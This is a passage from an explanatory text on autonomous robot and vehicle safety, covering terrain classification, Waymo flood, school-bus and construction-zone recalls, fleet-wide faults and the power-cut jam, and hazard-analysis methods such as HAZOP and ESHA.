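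| Patch | Measured shape | Cost | If the robot drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 40 cm step | 2.0 | It hits the rock |
| Tall grass | 60 cm step | 3.0 | The grass bends |
| Firm soil | 2-degree slope | 0.1 | It passes |
| Crust over loose sand | 2-degree slope | 0.1 | The wheels break through |

The rule makes opposite errors on grass and crust. It treats the grass as impassable and rates it worse than the rock, so a farm robot may take a long detour around a meadow or stop on a path that the grass has narrowed. It also rates the crust among the best ground on the map. Changing the limits cannot correct both errors. A step limit of 70 centimetres would let the robot into the grass but would also send it into the rock.

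Lidar can also help distinguish grass from rock, because some pulses pass between the blades of grass and reflect off the ground behind, while a rock reflects them all from its surface. But thick grass can hide a rock or a ditch, so software that deletes grass from the map creates a new hazard.

Learned methods use the ground's appearance as well as its shape. *Wild Visual Navigation* (2025), by Matías Mattamala, Jonas Frey and colleagues, describes one developed on the four-legged robot ANYmal. A person first steers the robot over suitable ground for a few minutes. The software compares the speed it commanded with the speed the robot reached, much as the slip formula does for a wheel, and gives the ground a high score where the two agree. It then finds the same ground in images taken before the robot stepped on it, and trains a small neural network to predict the score from appearance. Ground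 that looks very unlike anything the robot has walked on gets a low score.

The team tested the system in forests, parks and grassland, where it learned to identify traversable ground after less than five minutes of training on site. The robot then found its way around obstacles in high grass and followed a footpath for 1.4 kilometres. This is good evidence that a short demonstration can correct the grass error, but the evidence is weaker for wheeled robots because a leg can lift out of a soft patch that would trap a wheel.

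It also does little to correct the crust error, because the network learns from ground that the robot has crossed, and a crust may look just like soil that held. The robot would have to break through a crust at least once to learn the difference from experience, and that is how Spirit got stuck.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

Water hides the ground completely and can lift a vehicle off it. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo driverless car entered a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, during intense rain, and the flow pulled it in, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). The water carried the car into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), but nobody was hurt.

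According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), one of its cars, on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Glare and reflections can hide water from sensors, but this car had detected it. The report describes a general defect in which cars on faster roads may slow but not stop when they detect a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Waymo recalled all 3,791 driving systems in its cars capable of driverless operation.

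The software in San Antonio thus detected the hazard, but its rule for setting the speed in response was wrong. A sharper camera might have helped the Serve robot in Chicago, whose sensors missed the glass altogether, but it would not have fixed this fault.

The word "potentially" complicates this a little. The software had evidently found water without establishing whether the car could get through, so a better estimate of depth might also have prevented the accident. In principle, a car with a detailed map can calculate one:

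depth = height of the water surface − mapped height of the road

Waymo says its system is designed to tell puddles from flooded roads, according to Motor1. But the calculation is reliable only if the road is still where the map puts it, and it gives no information about the water's current. Some uncertainty will remain in any storm, so the car needs a safe response to water it cannot assess.

Slowing down is a sensible response to many uncertain hazards, because it reduces the damage from something like a pothole and leaves more time to look. It helps much less in deep water, which can float a car at any speed. For example, if a 2,200-kilogram car has a watertight floor of 8 square metres, water 20 centimetres above the floor supports 1,600 kilograms of the car and leaves only 600 pressing on the tyres. Assuming a friction coefficient of 0.5, the tyres can then resist a sideways push of about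 2,900 newtons, and a current of roughly 2.6 metres per second against the side of the car would make it slide. With water 10 centimetres above the floor, the current would have to reach about 5.5 metres per second.

The report leaves the cause of the defect blank. The rule may exist because stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, which would fit with the defect concerning only faster roads. If this guess is right, the behaviour was a reasonable compromise for shallow water that the software also applied to deep water.

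On the day of the accident, Waymo changed its weather controls and maps to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall report describes this interim remedy as a narrower operating domain, though Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) calls it a software update. The remedy makes a car less likely to encounter floodwater, but nothing in the report suggests that it changed what the car does when that happens.

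### Atlanta in May

The weakness of that approach showed a month later, on 20 May, when more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the evening rush hour. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that one car needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were temporarily held up. The streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory went out. Waymo does not rely only on official alerts to decide when to hold its cars back, but in this storm the restrictions evidently came too late.

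Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, got stuck three times in one of the cars on what should have been a 20-minute trip. The car first tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, by her account, and stayed there for five to ten minutes before getting out on its own. It then took the right-hand lane under a bridge and got stuck, although the water was shallower on the left, where other cars were getting through.

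Her account suggests more than one kind of failure. She describes a car entering water at normal speed, whereas the car in the recall report slows first. The software may have missed the water or judged it shallow, and a passenger cannot tell which. In the car park, the default of stopping somewhere safe led the car into water, because a place away from traffic can still be flooded.

Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of flood risk, and its San Antonio service had been closed since April. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, University of South Carolina law professor Bryant Walker Smith called the pause responsible in the short term, but said a taxi service cannot stop for bad weather indefinitely because everyone else still has to travel in it.

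### San Francisco in November

On 18 November 2026, downtown San Francisco received 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stranded in flooded streets. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend service until about 11 a.m.

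Unlike the San Antonio car, several of these cars stopped. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that halted on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the few passable lanes. Other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get past, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). One passenger said his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Another waited half an hour on Fell Street while three support workers tried to get her car into the right-hand lane.

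This evidence does not establish that Waymo had replaced one wrong response with its opposite. These were city streets, and the recall concerned faster roads, where the software may still behave differently. Some cars also still entered the water. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports one disabled in a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. Oak Street does show that stopping is not enough in a flood, because the car also has to stop where others can pass, and preferably turn back while it still can.

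### Whether a final remedy exists

According to the recall report, Waymo was still developing the final remedy. In its reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing that remedy. No such report appears to have been published by late November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) does set out a software remedy, but it covers a later recall over freeway construction zones.

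Waymo has changed its software in the meantime. When it reopened in San Antonio in September, it said its cars could detect floodwater better and adjust their routes, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) also lists floodwater detection among the updates. Neither article identifies these changes as the recall's final remedy. Better detection would address only part of the defect, since the car in April had detected the water. Adjusting routes comes closer to addressing the rest, but Waymo has not said how a car now chooses between slowing, stopping and turning round.

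For the next storm, Waymo went back to keeping its cars off the road, suspending its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the forecast rain and coastal flooding arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This works when a forecast gives enough warning, but a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day. When the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo in May how a car would respond to a burst main, the company did not answer.

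## Conflicting rules and faults shared by a whole fleet

In the San Antonio flood, the car's software detected the hazard but chose the wrong response. A robot makes such choices many times a second. It has built-in behaviours for tasks such as following a route, keeping clear of people and giving way to buses. Two behaviours that work well separately may require opposite actions, but the robot's wheels can carry out only one command at a time.

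### Choosing between behaviours

The simplest way to resolve conflicts between rules is for designers to rank them in a fixed order. The highest-ranked rule whose condition holds takes control, much as a higher layer in Brooks's robot can override a lower one. This makes the robot fairly predictable, but a high-ranked rule takes over completely whenever its condition seems to be met, even if the evidence is weak or a lower rule matters more in that place.

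Weighted costs allow compromises. For each possible action, the planner calculates

total cost = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

where each c measures how badly the action breaks one rule and each w sets how much that rule matters. The robot takes the action with the lowest total. The drawback is that small costs can add up and outweigh a serious one. If passing a stopped school bus costs 100 points and every second of waiting adds 2 points to the cost of staying, the car waits for 50 seconds and then passes the bus. Engineers who tested it only at short stops would never see this. They can prevent it with a hard constraint, which removes an action from the list before the planner compares costs, but too many hard constraints may leave no action at all, and the robot freezes.

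In learned choice, a network sets the trade-off from recorded driving or from trial and reward. Nobody writes down how much weight each rule gets, so engineers cannot simply look up which one takes priority. A network that learns from recorded driving may also copy drivers' bad habits, such as passing a stopped school bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined video of a school bus that had stopped in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. Its report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), counts six vehicles that drove past the bus, only one of them driverless.

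Whichever method they use, designers cannot easily check every combination of rules. Twenty rules form 190 pairs and 100 rules form 4,950, and a pair may conflict only in rare situations. When a rule applies also depends on estimates, such as whether a bus is about to pull out. If an update changes the estimate, two rules that never applied at the same time before can begin to conflict, even though nobody has edited either one.

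### The school-bus recall

In 2025, Waymo's cars had conflicting rules for school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The cars were designed to do this, but they also had features to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Both behaviours are sensible, since a car should also move if it is blocking a bus that is trying to leave.

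According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they combined like this:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm.
2. While it was yielding, the software judged that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. It concluded that the car should move on to get out of the way.
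4. The car drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its arm.

The features meant to avoid impeding traffic had been in the software before without causing this. A release dated 20 August 2025 triggered them by changing how the software predicted the intentions of other road users.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Let p be the software's estimate of the chance that the car is impeding the bus. The penalty for staying is 100 × p, and the penalty for driving past the bus is 40. If the old prediction method gives p as 0.1, the penalty for staying is 10 and the car waits. If the new method gives 0.6 in the same scene, the penalty for staying is 60 and the car drives past. Both rules and both weights are unchanged. The new method might be more accurate on average across all traffic, so a test of prediction alone could make the update look like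 an improvement.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo's release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches the fleet broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is still out |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events identify the cause |
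| 30 October | A company safety committee decides on a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The hotfix reaches all affected cars |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. The new software no longer prioritises moving out of a vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus. In the example, this would mean raising the penalty for passing to more than 100, so that no estimate of p could outweigh it.

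Waymo knew of no collisions, but twelve events without a collision are still compatible with a risk of up to about 22% per event. The real risk was probably far lower, because the functions that detect and avoid pedestrians kept working while the car drove past.

### Whether the repair worked

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the hotfix. The Austin school district had recorded 19 cases when it wrote to Waymo, including five that, according to The Robot Report, came after the company had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) puts the count at 23 by late January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles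 and that most of the incidents under review happened after the date on which Waymo said it had finished the repair.

The hotfix may still have done its own task despite these numbers, because a car can pass a school bus for other reasons. The driverless car in the NTSB's video, a Waymo, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then queried remote assistance, a service in which a person answers a robot's questions or guides it over a network, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. A better ranking of the two rules would not have helped, because the false information came from a person.

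The problem may also be older than the August release. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools have counted nine violations since May 2025, and the recalled software did not exist in May. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo and the Austin district met in December to review data on different light patterns and conditions. This suggests that they were looking at how well the cars recognise the signals as well as at what the cars do next.

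Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Austin had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school, which would have worked whatever the cause. Waymo refused when it announced the recall because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

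### The construction-zone recall

Another conflict arose on freeways on 11 April 2026, when a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had failed to recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at noticing and responding to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones from the neighbouring lane into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributes this to software that prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

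The two causes need different repairs. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 30 points to staying behind a hazard and 20 to crossing a line of cones, so the car crosses. Raising the penalty for crossing to 200 solves this, but only if the software identifies the cones as marking a construction zone. Otherwise it applies no penalty for crossing, whatever value the designers chose, and the car may cross for a much smaller reason.

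Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall of 3,871 driving systems on 8 June. It began updating the software on 16 June, started to return to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update improves recognition of construction zones and ranks them above other freeway hazards. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which helps even when recognition is uncertain. A car at 25 miles per hour has about 15% of the kinetic energy it has at 65, so a collision with a road worker is likely to be much less severe. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistance to step in.

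A single release introduced the bus fault, but this recall covers software going back to March 2022, so no single update seems to have caused the problem. It may have gone unnoticed until the fleet had encountered enough roadworks.

### One error, many cars

Human drivers also misread roadworks, but they tend to do so independently of one another. Suppose 100 drivers pass a closure and each has an independent 1% chance of driving into it. On average one driver enters each closure, and seven or more enter at only about one closure in 14,000. If instead 100 cars run identical software that misreads one closure in every 100, the average is still one error per closure, but all 100 errors occur at the same closure. Seven cars entering in one day looks much more like the second case, even if they did not all enter at the same spot.

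A large fleet also encounters rare situations quickly. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. At that rate, a fault that appears once in a million miles appears about twice a week, while a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years. The agency had a single incident to investigate, but judged from the fleet's mileage that earlier ones were likely.

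Shared software also has an advantage, because one repair can correct every car. Waymo's hotfix reached more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers, but the August release had spread through the fleet the same way.

### Cars that honk at each other

Some faults appear only when robots of the same kind meet. Waymo's cars honk when another vehicle reverses towards them, according to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*. Waymo said in ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024) that this was meant to prevent slow-speed crashes. On a street, the horn alerts a driver backing out of a parking space who has not seen the car.

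In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars waited and recharged between rides in a San Francisco car park. They often reversed near each other, and each time a horn could sound, even though the other car had no driver to hear it. The honking woke neighbours in the middle of the night. Randol White, who lived next door, told the Los Angeles Times that he had found it funny at first (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024).

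heise online describes chain reactions among the cars. One way to get them is for a car that makes room for another to reverse towards a third. If each manoeuvre leads to m further manoeuvres on average, one departure produces 1/(1 − m) manoeuvres in total. That is two if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9, so a slightly fuller car park can become much noisier. Unlike two robots that deadlock in a narrow passage, these cars could still get where they were going. The rule had simply lost its purpose.

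The honking began on 28 July and continued after at least two software updates, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

### The cul-de-sac in Atlanta

In 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in northwest Atlanta, complained that empty Waymo cars kept driving in, turning round at the end and leaving. One neighbour counted 50 between six and seven in the morning, according to WSB-TV's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, circle cul-de-sac for hours with no passengers*. When a resident put a child-shaped warning sign in the road, the cars did not pass it, and at one point eight were stuck while trying to turn round.

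The two numbers are consistent. If 50 cars arrive in an hour and we assume each stays three minutes, the street holds 2.5 cars on average. If the sign stops them from leaving, eight cars collect in just under ten minutes.

Waymo said that its cars wait in busy areas so that they can respond quickly to demand. If each car separately calculates the best place to wait or turn, using the same map and the same rule, they may all choose the same street, even if nothing in the street itself attracted them. A human driver would see the queue and go elsewhere. A planner can spread the cars out by penalising a street for each car already heading there, or by picking at random among streets that are almost as good as the best one.

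This explanation is a guess. Waymo said it had worked with its fleet partner to correct the routing but did not explain what had sent the cars to that street, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*. The case is therefore better evidence of a shared error than of a conflict between rules. The counts come from neighbours. When WSB-TV's crew visited in mid-morning, they saw one Waymo, with a person in the driver's seat.

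### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, the cars send remote assistance a request to confirm that they may cross, then wait for the answer, which usually comes promptly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

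The rule about asking works only if somebody is free to answer. When a single light fails, only the few cars that meet it need to ask, but in a power cut hundreds of cars need to ask at once. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first signals failed at about noon and caused little trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests began to rise well above their usual level. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

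A queue of this kind grows quickly once requests exceed capacity. Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars in March, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If all 70 are on duty and each answer takes 30 seconds, they can handle 140 requests a minute. That is enough if the fleet normally sends 100 a minute, but if the power cut adds 80 more, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait almost three minutes for an answer. The growth eventually slows because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then those cars are already stopped in the road.

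Robotaxis can also block one another. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on the flood pauses, noticed this in pictures of the power cut. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that the jam may not clear unless someone frees particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats every car as independent. Adding operators would shorten the queue, but they still wouldn't know which car to move.

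Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. KQED and SFCTA, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they appear to be confusing stops with cars. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of all the stops, and crews had to collect it after most of the others.

The harm was serious in a few places. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Mayor Daniel Lurie said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the streets.

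Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The company's timetable partly supports his view, since almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. But the cars' software also played a part, because it controlled when they sent requests and where they waited.

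Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having no power, so that cars there need to ask for help less often. This removes the shared cause that overloaded the operators in December, but a different one could overload them again. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars again blocked junctions, although the traffic lights had not failed. This happened after more than 100,000 people had watched fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront, and some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, citing the New York Times). Missy Cummings of George Mason University sees a wider weakness in relying on remote help and wants regulators to set rules for it, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

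### What the safety figures measure

Waymo responds to such cases by arguing that its cars crash less than people do. *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026) presents this argument to drivers in Atlanta. At the San Francisco hearing in March, the company claimed an 88% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse, compared with human drivers in the city. If the figure is right, the safety benefit outweighs a lot of nuisance from honking.

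However, the comparison counts crashes, and most of the behaviour described here did not cause any. The figure does not change when a car holds up an ambulance or passes a school bus without hitting a child. Waymo also states that its published comparison uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so it does not cover driving through a freeway construction zone.

Waymo made a narrower comparison after one of its cars struck a girl near her school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and her injuries were minor. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that in its peer-reviewed model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. At under 6 miles per hour, the car had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had at 14. But the model covers "this same situation",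 which seems to include the approach speed. A careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have been going slower than 17. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are supposed to behave near schools at that time of day.

Critics mostly point to disruption. NHTSA has described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. Koopman worries about a possible disaster, such as an earthquake that leaves thousands of robotaxis stopped in the road. Lists of incidents also have gaps as evidence, because they don't give a rate and rarely include the ambulances that human drivers delay.

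| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse | Crashes in San Francisco against a human benchmark | Illegal or obstructive driving without a crash |
| Impact at under 6 mph, not 14 | Braking in one collision, against a model | Whether the car should have approached more slowly |
| 1,593 long stops | Every stop of two minutes or more in the blackout area | How many of them blocked anyone |
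| An ambulance delayed for 40 minutes | Harm in one emergency | How often human drivers cause similar delays |

A fleet with a good crash record can still fail all at once. The record is an average over miles already driven, mostly on ordinary days, so it gives little information about a shared fault that appears only in an earthquake.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, is confident that the company's cars do better than people around stopped school buses, and its Safety Board reviewed human violation rates before deciding on the recall. The five other vehicles in the NTSB's video make the claim believable, but the recall report gives no rates for either group. Dividing each group's illegal passes by its encounters with stopped school buses on the same streets would allow a fair, direct comparison.

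## Finding hazards on paper before a robot is built

Waymo learned of its school-bus fault from cars that were already on the road. Hazard analysis is a structured search, done largely on paper, for ways a system could cause harm. It is meant to find such problems earlier, while the design is still easy to change.

The search starts from a description of what the robot should do and where, which may at first be only a list of tasks. A small team works through the description, asks what could go wrong at each point and writes the answers in a table. A typical row names a hazard, its consequences and possible causes, and a safety requirement that would remove the hazard or make it less dangerous. Engineers then design the robot to meet these requirements and test whether it does. The questions the team asks largely determine what the table contains.

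### Asking how each function can fail

In Functional Hazard Assessment, which comes from the aircraft industry, a team considers what happens if each function of a system fails to operate, operates when it shouldn't, or operates wrongly. In HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which comes from chemical plants, the team combines guide-words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For example, "more" with "temperature" prompts the team to think about overheating.

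Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (*Environmental Hazard Analysis*, 2014) tried a related method, SHARD, on a design for a robot waiter. In six sessions at Bristol Robotics Laboratory between April and June 2011, they applied its six guide-words for software (omission, commission, early, late, coarse error and subtle error) to tasks such as picking up a drink. The method worked well for faults inside the robot. For example, a gripper that holds a cup too weakly may drop it later and spill the drink on the floor, so the team recommended a pressure sensor separate from the main controller.

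However, the team kept drifting from discussing the robot to discussing the café. They could not judge how serious it would be for the robot to cross the room too fast without knowing what it might hit, since a chair would fall over but a child could be badly hurt. None of the guide-words prompted anyone to list chairs or children, and the analysis included only the outside objects that the robot's task already involved.

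Function-based methods therefore tend to miss non-mission interactions, which are encounters unrelated to the robot's task. They can still identify some of the resulting behaviour. If a team asks what happens when the function "stop at a drop" operates unintentionally, it will consider a robot that stops on a level floor. But the team would probably blame a faulty sensor, because the method doesn't prompt it to think of a black rug. Dogramadzi and colleagues also warn that a set of guide-words that looks complete can mislead a manufacturer into thinking its list of hazards is complete too.

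### Starting from the surroundings

The Bristol team's alternative, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), begins with the robot's working environment. The team uses guide-words to list what is there, then imagines the robot encountering each item.

| Class | Guide-words | Examples in a café |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other features | Doorway, tiled floor, low sun |
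| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, linear, surface and volumetric obstacles | Lamp, cable, spilt water, chair |
| Agents, which move with a purpose | Automatic systems, autonomous systems, animals, humans | Automatic door, cleaning robot, guide dog, child |

The guide-words for obstacles describe how an object would appear to the robot's sensors. A list of every kind of object would be endless, but the team argues that anything with a shape must look like a point, a line, a surface or a solid, so these four categories can cover everything. People still have to think of examples for each category.

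Take a guide dog lying beside its owner's chair, which belongs under "animals". The analysis would go like this:

1. Describe the normal encounter. The robot drives past the chair and leaves room for the dog.
2. Imagine how it could go wrong. The robot's lidar scans half a metre above the floor and misses the dog.
3. Record the harm. A wheel runs over the dog's paw, and the dog jumps up and pulls its owner over.
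4. Derive a safety requirement. The robot must detect objects close to the floor.

The task "serve drinks" would not have led to this requirement. In the table below, the wet floor and the doorstep come from a worksheet that a group filled in at a 2011 workshop. The doormat is an added example.

| Feature | Normal encounter | What goes wrong | Possible harm | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
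| Water or broken glass on the floor | The robot drives across the floor | Its wheels slip | It falls over | Drive slowly; detect and avoid irregular patches |
| Doorstep | The robot drives over it | It falls | It hits people or damages property | Remove small steps; fit a sensor that points at the floor |
| Black doormat | The robot drives over it | Its cliff sensor registers a drop and it stops in the doorway | It blocks the way out during a fire | Test the sensor on dark floors; let staff push the robot aside |

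As the doorstep shows, a safety measure can change the building or the robot.

### What the Bristol trials found

At the workshop in September 2011, a group of four worked on the robot waiter for less than two hours and found many possible hazards and safety measures. But they needed help from the method's developers and ignored the column for details of how an encounter fails. Participants in one of the day's two sessions also filled in the table in a haphazard order, which made it easier to overlook something.

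The other session analysed a search-and-rescue robot. Its worksheet covers burning rooms and the edges of vertical drops, and one suggestion was an explosive bolt to anchor the robot before it fell. Participants said the method made them consider problems they might otherwise have missed. But nobody on the project knew enough about rescue work to judge the list with confidence, and a guide-word such as "terrain surfaces" is of limited use to someone unfamiliar with collapsed buildings.

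The most extensive trial was a master's project in 2012 on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student's list included full-height mirrors and windows, thick carpets, spilt beads, pets and people on stretchers. For a staircase, the student considered that the robot might fail to notice the stairs or mistake them for a wall, and proposed measures including a gate, a sensor facing the floor and training for users. The student drew up the list by brainstorming, without surveying a real care home. Dogramadzi and colleagues say a commercial product would need such a survey.

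These trials show that beginners can use the guide-words to find hazards unrelated to a robot's task. No comparison group looked for hazards by just walking around a café and taking notes, so it is unclear whether the guide-words help a team find more than it would that way. None of the trials analysed a robot completely. The method's developers expected it to suit fairly simple robots in predictable places. They thought that a robot with many tasks and locations would eventually have to identify new hazards itself while working, because listing them all by hand would take too much effort.

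### The missing proof of completeness

In 2021, Christopher Harper, one of the method's developers, and Praminda Caleb-Solly acknowledged that the guide-words are based on an informal idea of how objects look to a robot, mainly through a camera, and that nobody has proved them complete. Participants in later workshops gave generally positive comments, but most were robotics researchers and students, so their comments are weak evidence of how well the method would work for professional safety engineers.

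Another problem is the number of combinations. Suppose a team lists 60 features of a café and considers five ways for each encounter to go wrong, in four kinds of lighting. This gives 1,200 rows, or 100 hours of work at five minutes a row. If the team also considers every pair of features, such as a guide dog on a wet floor, the 1,770 pairs add 35,400 rows. These would take another 2,950 hours, well over a year of full-time meetings.

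Harper and Caleb-Solly propose replacing the informal guide-words with an ontology, a formal classification of the kinds of things that exist and how they relate. Its categories should cover everything without overlapping, which would also reduce the number of combinations. They chose the existing Unified Foundational Ontology and planned to modify it where its categories left gaps. More specific classifications for roads or care homes would then build on it.

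One planned addition is boundaries that exist only by convention, such as the centre line of a road. This would help with a case like the delivery robot in Arizona. Police tape would count as a linear obstacle under the 2014 guide-words, and a robot might try to drive around it. But the robot has to stay out of the area behind the tape, and part of that area's edge may be just a gap between two police cars.

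The two researchers do not expect the classification to be complete at every level, since even a short list of road parts, such as bends and junctions, can produce an endless variety of roads. They hope that a formal structure will at least show where the gaps are. In 2021 they had no results to report from trying the improved method on assistive robots and a driverless vehicle, for which the hazards would also supply scenes to simulate. Even a classification proved complete would leave much of the work to people. The category "ambient conditions", for example, already covers all weather, but somebody still has to think of rain washing the glass of a bus shelter clean.

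### Looking for departures from the script

Another approach keeps HAZOP's guide-words but applies them to the whole encounter between a person and a robot. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) combines HAZOP with the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a set of diagrams software engineers use to describe systems. The diagrams show the conditions that must hold before, during and after each task, and the order in which the person and the robot act. An analyst then applies guide-words to every condition and action.

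One of Guiochet's examples is MIRAS, a robotic walking frame that helps patients stand up. The robot must be in front of the patient before they stand. Using the guide-word "no", the analyst supposes that this condition is false and sees that the patient may fall when they try to stand. Applying six guide-words to each of the task's nine conditions gives 54 possible deviations.

For the robot waiter, one condition might be that the customer is holding the cup before the gripper opens. Applying the guide-word "other than" to this condition gives the case where the robot judges it to be true when it is false. The customer may have touched the cup and then reached for a phone, so the gripper opens and hot coffee spills although no part has failed. The method therefore covers human behaviour better than an analysis of the gripper alone.

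Guiochet reports how much work the method took in three projects. The figures below add together the deviations from conditions and from actions.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations with a meaningful interpretation | Hazards listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAS walking frame | 993 | 297 | 16 |
| PHRIENDS, a mobile factory robot with an arm | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
| SAPHARI, a later factory robot of the same kind | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

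Each study took one analyst less than half a month, after experts had helped check the diagrams. Many deviations lead to the same hazard, so the number of meaningful deviations is a poor guide to the number of hazards. SAPHARI had a fifth as many meaningful deviations as PHRIENDS but a longer list of hazards.

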